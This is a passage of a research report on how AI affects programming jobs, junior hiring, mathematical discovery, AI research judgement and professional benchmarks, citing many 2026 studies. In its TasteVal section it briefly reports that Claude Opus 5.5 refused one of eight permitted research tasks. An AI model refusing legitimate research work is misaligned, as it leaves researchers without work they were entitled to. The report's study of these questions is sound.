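In Microsoft's Copilot trial, 79 per cent of junior developers and 74 per cent of senior ones eventually adopted the tool. But when the company introduced command-line agents in early 2026, juniors were less likely than mid-level engineers to try the Copilot agent and seniors were more likely, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). One developer thought that agents suit experienced people, who can break work into small pieces and check each result, and doubted that juniors "who 'don't know what they don't know'" could use them as well.

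A study of Cursor's users by Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, found a similar reversal. According to RDEL's summary, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents*, developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted 6 per cent more of the agent's code, whereas with autocomplete the less experienced had accepted more. Experienced developers also wrote more plans before coding, according to Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, an article on Cursor's website, so their higher acceptance rate may not simply reflect less careful checking. Companies merged 39 per cent more code changes once the agent became Cursor's default, and they did not reverse changes noticeably more often over the next six months. *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a small study of 20 developers, suggests how the planning works. The seniors in the study defined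 the limits of a change, showed the agent examples of code to imitate, and then refined the result in rounds.

Anthropic has much more data and a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. It also judged whether the session succeeded. A success counted as verified if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests.

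| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, and experts did only a little better than intermediates. This suggests that agents amplify skill mainly at the bottom of the range. The comparisons control for the type and value of the work, but Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected it or it corrected the user, so a session that goes badly probably makes anyone look like a novice.

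The reversal is less clear than these studies suggest. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports on a study of code on GitHub, where most open-source programmers keep their work. By the end of 2024, before agents were common, AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6 per cent, and experienced developers had benefited most, which conflicts with the Copilot trials. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds larger gains among less active developers for tools up to and including agents. Less active developers aren't necessarily less skilled, though, and may just have another job.

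### Far more code, slightly more software

Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted each generation of AI tools, and compared each with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete raised commits (saved changes to a program) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the cumulative increase to 140 per cent, and adding unsupervised agents brought it to 180 per cent. But software releases rose by only 30 per cent. The number of new apps on the main app stores has multiplied since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown.

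Their explanation is that people still do the later stages of the work. Someone has to review the code, decide whether it does what the customer needs, and release it. In their model, each stage combines what the previous one delivers with human effort, and neither can easily stand in for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25, a low value. With equal weights on the two inputs, chosen here for simplicity, one stage looks like this:

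Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the code arriving from the previous stage, H is human effort at this stage, and Y is the output. If X and H are both 1, Y is 1. If AI raises X to 2.8, as with commits, Y rises only to 1.24. Even with unlimited code, Y can't exceed 1.26 unless people review more code or review it faster.

Code reviewers are often senior developers. An agent that writes code therefore takes over work that juniors did a lot of and creates more review work for seniors.

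### Code that Claude writes at Anthropic

The companies that build the models have gone furthest in automating programming. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae (2026). Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. METR estimated that Claude Code had written about 4 per cent of commits across GitHub in early 2026.

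Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review instead of writing code line by line, so much of their AI use is only partly autonomous and falls between the two categories. Among Claude Code's users in general, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do in a typical session, and Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Engineers can let AI write nearly all the code and still do most of the planning. If writing code takes a third of an engineer's week, an AI that writes 90 per cent of it has taken over 30 per cent of the job. The 45-fold increase also calls for caution, because Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside developers raised lines of code by 741 per cent but releases by only 20 per cent.

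Still, the limits on autonomous use are loosening. In tests by June 2026, the best agents could complete software tasks on their own that would take a person hours. Users who let Claude make most of the planning decisions got longer runs of work from each instruction than other users did.

### Young workers on American payrolls

If AI does most of the coding that beginners used to do, we might expect companies to hire fewer beginners. The most-discussed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which covers all occupations. It uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. The main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to AI, using ratings that earlier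 researchers produced with GPT-4, and follows employment by age in each fifth.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. By June 2026 the exposed occupations had 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent fewer in July 2025. Software development and customer support are among the occupations affected, but excluding all computer jobs or all technology firms leaves the gap much the same.

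Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 per cent. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total. Employment grew by 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth.

Young people's employment fell behind mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Young workers who already had an exposed job were no more likely than others to leave it or lose it. Base pay barely diverged either, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in exposed jobs.

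Employment growth also varied with how people use AI in an occupation. Anthropic publishes data on whether users delegate a kind of task to Claude or work through it with Claude. In occupations where delegation was one standard deviation more common, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less. The association weakens steadily with age and disappears for the oldest groups. Where working with Claude was more common, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

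### Firms that took up AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, while *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms, using LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American employers from 2015 to 2025. Firms count as adopters if they advertised for someone to build generative AI into their operations. Only 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025, but they accounted for about 16 per cent of the jobs in the data.

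Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From the first quarter of 2023 it fell at adopters relative to other firms, and after six quarters the gap was about 9 per cent. In the May 2026 version of the paper, the figure also holds when juniors are compared with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hit a firm's whole staff at once. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. As in the payroll data, the fall in junior employment came mainly from firms hiring fewer juniors. Adopters lost fewer juniors than before and promoted slightly more.

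The definition misses firms whose staff use AI without an official project, and if those firms also cut junior hiring, the true effect is larger than 9 per cent. But neither study is an experiment, and the adopters also differ from other firms in size and many other ways.

### Is AI the cause?

The timing complicates the case that AI caused the fall in junior hiring, which started within months of ChatGPT's release, when its models could not do much of a junior's job. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) points to two papers that find hiring in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT existed, after the US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were acting on what they expected AI to do, because leaving a post unfilled is cheaper than dismissing someone later. They can't test this, and they concede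 that the fall in junior hiring may prove temporary if firms expected too much of AI.

Interest rates seem a less likely cause of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity changes their estimate for young workers from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points, but their measure dates from before 2020 and captures goods industries better than offices, so the control is weaker than it looks. The timing is better evidence, since the gap kept widening through mid-2026, after rates had stabilised and come down. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that juniors at adopting firms react differently to surprise changes in interest rates.

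Companies also hired too many people in the pandemic. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 or so points of that drop reversed the earlier gain by late 2022. The remaining 17 came afterwards, and a simple return to normal can't explain them.

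The strongest objection concerns education. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the shortfall in the most exposed fifth drops from 18 points to 9 and is only borderline significant. This control may remove part of AI's real effect, if AI is good at what universities teach, or it may remove a rival cause, if the pandemic damaged young people's education. The gap also appears in jobs that few graduates do, where it extends to workers up to 30, which is evidence that AI is a cause. Remote work could also explain the gap, because new staff learn less from colleagues they never see. Some researchers find that it explains much of the pattern in other data, but it explains little in the payroll data.

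Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that between 2022 and 2024 the relative fall for young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration. A fall of this kind in white-collar work is therefore credible, but 19 per cent is probably too high for the country as a whole.

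Other economists have found no effect, or the opposite one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites work by Johnston and Makridis, who find that employment rose in more exposed sectors up to 2024. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect on pay or hours, and their estimates rule out an average change of more than about 2 per cent. However, an average over all ages can hide a fall among a small group, and the American payroll data also show little overall change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object in general to comparing adopters with non-adopters, because the two groups differ to begin with and other firms may change their hiring in anticipation. This objection applies to the Danish result and equally to Hosseini and Lichtinger's,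 which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite as support.

On the evidence so far, AI has probably caused some of the fall in junior hiring since 2023, but nobody yet knows how much.

### Weak programmers or simple work?

The hiring studies sort people by age or job title, and young programmers are not necessarily bad ones, but they do similar work. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched job advertisements to a standard list of tasks and found that, after 2023, firms that had adopted AI dropped tasks exposed to it from their advertisements for juniors but not from those for seniors. Juniors did not take over seniors' tasks in exchange.

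This also explains how AI can help juniors most in experiments while firms hire fewer of them. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, AI automates some of a junior's tasks and lets fewer juniors do the rest. Juniors gain only if AI also enables them to take over some senior work, and the job advertisements show little sign of that.

Turning a clear plan into working code took years to learn and paid well, so the lost work was not quite "simple". In Autor and Thompson's terms it was an expert task, as knowing the streets was for taxi drivers. People outside software can now do much of it. In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and people in other jobs 29 per cent, and managers did slightly better than software engineers. AI took over coding work that programmers of every rank did. Senior programmers still had planning,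 design and review, while beginners had much less left.

The one piece of evidence on which juniors lost the most jobs comes from Hosseini and Lichtinger, who graded juniors by the prestige of their university. Those from middling universities lost the most jobs relative to other firms, and those from the most and the least prestigious lost fewer. This may mean that AI overtook the median beginner first, but a university's reputation is only a rough guide to skill, and graduates of the least prestigious universities may have kept more of their jobs because they were cheap to employ, like the weavers of striped cotton in the 1830s.

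Employment across the whole profession has not collapsed. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study of national survey data by two Federal Reserve economists, finds that employment in programming-heavy jobs was still growing after ChatGPT's release, but that growth slowed sharply, by more than a slowdown in the industries that employ coders can explain. TPRI (2026), a technology policy research group at Boston University, gives a reason to expect continued growth: cheaper and better software makes customers want more of it, and if demand rises enough, employers need more developers even though each program takes less labour. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) predicts that AI will not replace them in the future either. That prediction depends on people remaining the bottleneck in planning and review, and agents are already starting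 to do some of both.

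## Mathematicians and other researchers

In programming, AI took over much of the coding done by juniors before it got far with planning and review. In mathematics it reached the most admired work early, and during 2026 AI systems solved problems that leading specialists had failed to solve for decades, while people still chose most of the problems and worked out what the answers meant. Mathematics is therefore the best evidence for the claim that AI reaches elite work before ordinary work.

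### From arithmetic to open problems

In problem-solving itself, AI moved from easy problems to hard ones, but very fast. Leading models struggled with arithmetic in 2023, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for some of the world's best high-school students. Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so the result did not mean that AI could do research, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes.

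Ten months later, in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The underlying problem, from 1946, is how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the disproof the first autonomous AI result that was "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026).

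Performance was still uneven. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI on ten difficult problems from a project called First Proof. Together, four AI systems earned passing grades on seven of the ten, according to Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* in the Washington Post. In August, OpenAI published an early Astra model's solutions to ten major open problems. Finding them would have cost customers roughly $2,000 in computing, according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

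### Counting the solved problems

Counting solved problems on a fixed list is more useful than citing individual successes, which could be lucky or carefully chosen. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 through 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

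In djbinder's count, counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single case, made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-mentioned problems and a quarter of the results that people achieved on them over the past decade. This does not support the suspicion of some mathematicians that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples rather than proofs, which have to cover every case.

Mentions measure how famous a problem is, which is only loosely related to how hard it is. But famous problems have usually had the most attempts by good mathematicians, so the list is demanding. A bigger limitation, for judging what AI can do alone, is that the results include proofs by people with heavy AI assistance. For example, Levent Alpöge resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, on 20 November. He is an Anthropic employee and worked with the company's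 internal Claude models.

A more cautious assessment from August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), used older lists of problems, such as David Hilbert's problems and the Millennium Prize problems, and concluded that mathematics had probably accelerated but that the gain was hard to measure. The later results from October and November leave much less room for doubt.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The model solved 63 per cent of the 372 in full and proved special cases of another 27 per cent, so it fully solved about 6 per cent of all the problems it tried.

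A mathematician may spend years on a single problem, whereas the model spent an average of about three hours of ordinary computing on each result, so that rate is better than it sounds. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI paid between $1,700 and $17,000 for each full solution. The model would probably have failed on any one of these problems, as everyone else had. It outdid the profession partly by making thousands of cheap attempts in every field at once.

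Breadth also helped within individual proofs. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite technique that uses an object from ergodic theory (the study of the long-run behaviour of moving systems) to solve problems in geometry. OpenAI's model used it in two solutions that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". Another October paper proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and described its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A human specialist knows the methods of one or two fields well, while the model has learned the methods of nearly every field in training.

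### One proof, from conjecture to computer check

People and AI divided the work on the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus to an extreme degree, but according to the conjecture they can do so only briefly, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at its peak. The conjecture implies two other famous ones, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction.

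Mathematicians had already proved the low-dimensional cases. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang settled local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model produced a proof of local smoothing for every dimension, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026). The key step was constructing a new partial differential equation, which relates how a quantity changes in space and in time.

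By the next day OpenAI also had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI then asked outside experts how mathematicians might work with the company on the result. The experts advised it to publish, and OpenAI released both the model's written proof and the Lean version.

People proposed the conjecture, discovered why it mattered, proved the first cases and advised on publication. The model found the general proof and wrote it up. In August, people had still prepared OpenAI's manuscripts together with the model, so AI took over much of the writing within about two months of starting to solve major problems in batches.

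When a computer checks a proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture. For the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis this was easy, because the statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition. Of the 372 October results, 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

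### What mathematicians do besides proving theorems

Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, state them precisely, explain results to others and, in most university posts, teach. AI's skill at these tasks is harder to judge, because nobody can check them by computer or count them the way djbinder counted solved problems.

Stating a problem well is a skill in itself. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems Erdős left behind, many of them obscure. Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Mathematicians also need to know what others have already done. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", but someone had solved some of these years earlier.

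Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. Yuen proved a weak version of a theorem about quantum games in 2016 and always meant to return to the full version. A month before OpenAI solved the full version, Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on it without much progress. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen was pleased that the new proof started where the 2016 paper had stopped, but found the published account of the model's reasoning "opaque" and expected to need time to digest the proof.

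Some results create a lot of this work. In October OpenAI's system also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. Hundreds of papers had used it to argue that other problems are hard, so researchers now have to reconsider how fast computers could solve those problems. OpenAI asked three experts to lead the work of checking, studying and explaining the result, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis.

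In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) argues that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in all 372 papers if they understood them. Aaronson would like human understanding to stay at the centre of mathematics, but concedes that people could also leave it to AI to understand and apply the ideas. People have begun to do this. Four other papers in the October batch cite the one on the Riemann hypothesis, and the solution to another famous problem, Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, depends on two more of the new results.

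AI has overtaken the best mathematicians at proving conjectures that others have already posed. The work left to mathematicians includes ordinary duties such as teaching, but also some of their most prized work, such as proposing conjectures. Sogge's conjecture, for example, shaped a field for 35 years, and few mathematicians ever propose one as fruitful. Mathematicians have therefore lost a hard part of their job that carried much of its prestige, but kept work at both ends of the range of difficulty, which complicates the idea that AI reached elite work first.

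### Choosing experiments in AI research

Judgement can be studied more closely in AI research, because experiments there give measurable results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models and people choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting text to train a language model on or defending a model against hostile prompts. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so better programmers had no advantage. The coding agent was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

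Each attempt could use one graphics processor for 40 hours and had to finish within 120 hours of starting. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on their subject beforehand but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

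A model's multiplier is a ratio of computing times. It is 2 if the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing it with the experts on the other seven gives almost the same result. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

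An average of three experts tried each task. The best of three randomly chosen people is typically at about the 75th percentile of their group, so the standard was probably well above the median expert but below the best in the field. AI also started below this standard and rose to it. GPT-4 (2023) had a multiplier of 0.03, and Opus 4.8 had 0.84. Since December 2025 the multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months, so much of the recent gain is in speed.

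The transcripts show where good researchers are still better. The strongest experts first repeated an experiment to measure how much its result varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. Models also depended on having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop is not statistically clear with so few tasks. The experts could see the scoring method, so hiding it might have slowed them too.

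None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in published work, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72 per cent combined existing methods, 20 per cent tuned a standard recipe, and 8 per cent altered a method. In a few days of work on a set task, experts and models both mostly recombine existing methods. The result is weak evidence of who would do better over several years.

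TasteVal also did not test the choice of what to work on, where other tests suggest that AI still trails people. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with their preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

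Both tests give higher scores for agreeing with people. A brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would count as a miss in IdeaTaste, so AI's judgement might be better than these scores suggest, or at least different. TasteVal avoids this problem because it measures what the experiments achieved. Forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself depend heavily on these estimates of research judgement.

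### Inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the less tidy work of the company's own researchers. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for signs of trouble, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

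That same month, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture. The staff's agents may not have been using the same model, so the comparison is not strict, but it is a striking example of the jagged frontier. OpenAI's agents failed three quarters of the inference-coding tasks, even though the company's engineers do such work every day. AI is much further along with monitoring, which is more repetitive. So the order of automation in AI research looks more like that in programming than in mathematics.

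Researchers choose which tasks to give agents and presumably avoid those they expect the agents to fail, so the success rates probably overstate the agents' abilities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, while the heaviest users reached about $23,000. A company-wide average could obscure very different ways of working.

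In a broader estimate, Anthropic calculated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These shares are uncertain because Anthropic used ratings from its own models, but the rise is too large to dismiss. Claude wrote a far larger share of the company's code, which fits the evidence that Claude Code's users still made most of the decisions about what to do.

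### Which scientists gain from AI help

This report gives no weight to *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), the best-known study of AI in science at the time, because MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The paper, by MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, described an AI tool for finding new materials at a large American company. It claimed that the top scientists almost doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, which suggested that AI strongly amplifies differences in skill. Older articles about AI and inequality still cite it.

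Better evidence comes from a study of economists. EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* describes an October 2026 paper by Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang of the University of Michigan. They used publication records from the US National Bureau of Economic Research and a survey of 227 academic economists. After ChatGPT's release, economists without research assistants published a higher proportion of their papers in leading journals. Greater exposure to AI was associated with a smaller output gap between economists with and without assistants, but a larger one between senior and junior economists. They found only weak evidence that average output rose.

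Juniors used AI more heavily than seniors and were more likely to use agents, so reluctance to try it does not explain the wider gap. Jiang and Wang think AI makes projects easier to carry out, which helps people with little support and makes accumulated expertise more valuable. An economist with no assistant now has something like one, but a senior economist probably has more good ideas waiting to be carried out.

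A study of social and behavioural scientists found the opposite pattern on seniority, with especially clear gains from generative AI among early-career scholars. Its researchers report in ProMarket's *GenAI Is Already Boosting Scientific Output* (2026) that users published substantially more papers with no loss of quality. People working outside English-speaking countries also benefited more than most.

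The studies may disagree partly because they sampled different people. Members of the NBER network are already successful, so its junior economists are unusual, and few of them were struggling to write publishable English. Help with writing could matter more in a wider population, and beginners and non-native speakers need it most. But neither study was an experiment, and scientists who take up AI early may also differ from their colleagues in ambition.

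Seniority is also a poor measure of ability. Huang, Long and Pi (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, registered a randomised trial that deals with both problems. They planned to recruit more than 400 economics students, test their writing and literature searches, and then give AI help to a randomly chosen group, balancing strong and weak students across the groups. This design can show which students gain most on these tasks, but it does not test how well they choose research questions.

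## Tests and exposure scores across many occupations

The order of automation has differed by profession so far. Economists score jobs by how much of the work AI could do, and the scores show which occupations and pay levels it reaches. AI developers and researchers test models on finished work from dozens of professions, which comes closer to showing whether AI has passed the median worker or the best.

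### How an exposure score works

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor lists the tasks of each occupation. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 rate about 19,000 of these tasks for *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). In the paper's central measure, a task scored 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it took with no loss of quality, one half if the model would first need extra software, such as a link to a company's records, and 0 otherwise. A job's exposure score is the average of its task scores.

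Suppose a job has five equally important tasks. A language model could halve the time needed to draft letters and summarise reports (1 each), and with extra software it could search the firm's records (0.5). It could not meet clients or inspect buildings (0 each). The score is 2.5 divided by 5, or 0.5. This score doesn't mean that AI could replace half the people who do the job, or that any of them use AI.

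By this method, about 80 per cent of American workers had jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and about 19 per cent had jobs in which they could affect at least half.

### Which pay levels are most exposed

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether well-paid or badly paid workers were most exposed. Frey and Osborne, in *The Future of Employment* (2013), asked machine-learning specialists to label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, then used an algorithm to extend the labels to 702. They estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, and that the risk fell as pay and education rose.

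Webb, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), compared the wording of patents with that of job tasks. Robot patents overlapped most with low-paid jobs, software patents with middle-paid jobs, and AI patents with well-paid jobs, though the AI overlap was smaller for the very highest-paid. Eloundou and colleagues also found that exposure to language models was generally higher in better-paid jobs.

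Much of the disagreement comes from when each study was done and what it asked. Frey and Osborne asked whether machines, including robots, could take over a whole job, and treated originality, social skill and dexterity as the main obstacles. Well-paid jobs tend to need more originality and social skill. Their method rated writers, software developers and mathematicians as fairly safe because their work requires originality, but language models have since weakened that obstacle.

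Webb's comparison suggests that AI will not simply repeat job polarisation, because it reaches further up the pay scale than office software did. But Webb, like the economists who study polarisation, ranked occupations by pay, not the workers within each occupation.

### Why a score cannot rank workers

Everyone with the same job title gets the same exposure score. Eloundou and colleagues told their raters to imagine a worker with average expertise, so the score assumes an average worker. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, all the support agents would have had the same score, although the weakest gained far more from the AI assistant than the strongest.

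A score also leaves out whether the exposed tasks are the hard part of the job, which Autor and Thompson found to matter for pay. Freund and Mann address both problems in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2025). In their model, people in the same occupation are good at different tasks. When they simulate language models taking over information-processing in office jobs, the people who specialised in it leave and lose pay. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stay, and they earn more because they now spend more of their time on tasks they do well.

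A highly exposed occupation can have winners and losers among people who were equally productive before. But this result comes from a model and depends on estimates of skills that no database records directly.

Records of actual use contain information that exposure scores lack. For a report on conversations in November 2025, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts, including how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded. Such data can separate people who delegate a task to AI from people who work through it with AI, a distinction that mattered for young workers in the American payroll records. But the transcripts cover only one company's customers, and Claude judged its own success.

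### Blind comparison with professionals

Exposure scores rest on opinions about what AI could do. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) instead had AI do the work and asked professionals to compare it with a colleague's. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US output, and within them the 44 mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay, from lawyers and nurses to property managers and film editors. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60 per cent of its O*NET tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital.

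People with at least four years of experience in an occupation, and 14 on average, then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished answer to each. One task is to compile an insurance report from the notes of two private investigators. Other professionals from the same occupation compared the human and AI answers to 220 of the tasks without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

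In the first results, from September 2025, graders preferred the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, or called a tie 47.6 per cent of the time. A later *GDPval* poster put the top model at roughly 74 per cent, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) attributes that score to GPT-5.2 Pro. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

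Newer models are probably higher still. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which independently tests models on the same tasks, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in November 2026, but it compares models only with one another, not with people.

### From a win rate to a percentile

A win rate of 74 per cent doesn't by itself put AI at the 74th percentile. The answer depends on how much the quality of AI's work varies. Suppose the quality of professionals' work follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the quality of AI's work follows another with average m and standard deviation v. The gap between a random piece of each then also follows a bell curve, with average m and standard deviation √(1 + v²). The chance that AI's piece is better is

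win rate = Φ(m / √(1 + v²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

For a win rate of 74 per cent, the expression in brackets has to be 0.643. If AI's quality never varies, v is 0 and m is 0.643, so AI's work is better than 74 per cent of professionals' work. If AI's quality varies as much as theirs, v is 1 and m is 0.643 × √2, or 0.91. AI's average piece then has to be better than 82 per cent of theirs, to make up for its weaker pieces.

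| Model | Won or tied | Percentile if AI never varies | Percentile if AI varies as much as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025 | 47.6% | 48th | 47th |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, by February 2026 | 74% | 74th | 82nd |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 84.9% | 85th | 93rd |

On this reading, AI went from just below the middle of a group of experienced professionals to well into the upper half in about seven months.

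These percentiles compare the AI with individual pieces of work, and its percentile among workers can differ. A good accountant sometimes writes a poor report, so workers' averages vary less than individual pieces do. If half the variation in quality is between workers and half is within each worker's own output, a perfectly consistent AI that wins 74 per cent of comparisons would be at about the 82nd percentile of workers instead of the 74th.

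### Ties, experts and clear instructions

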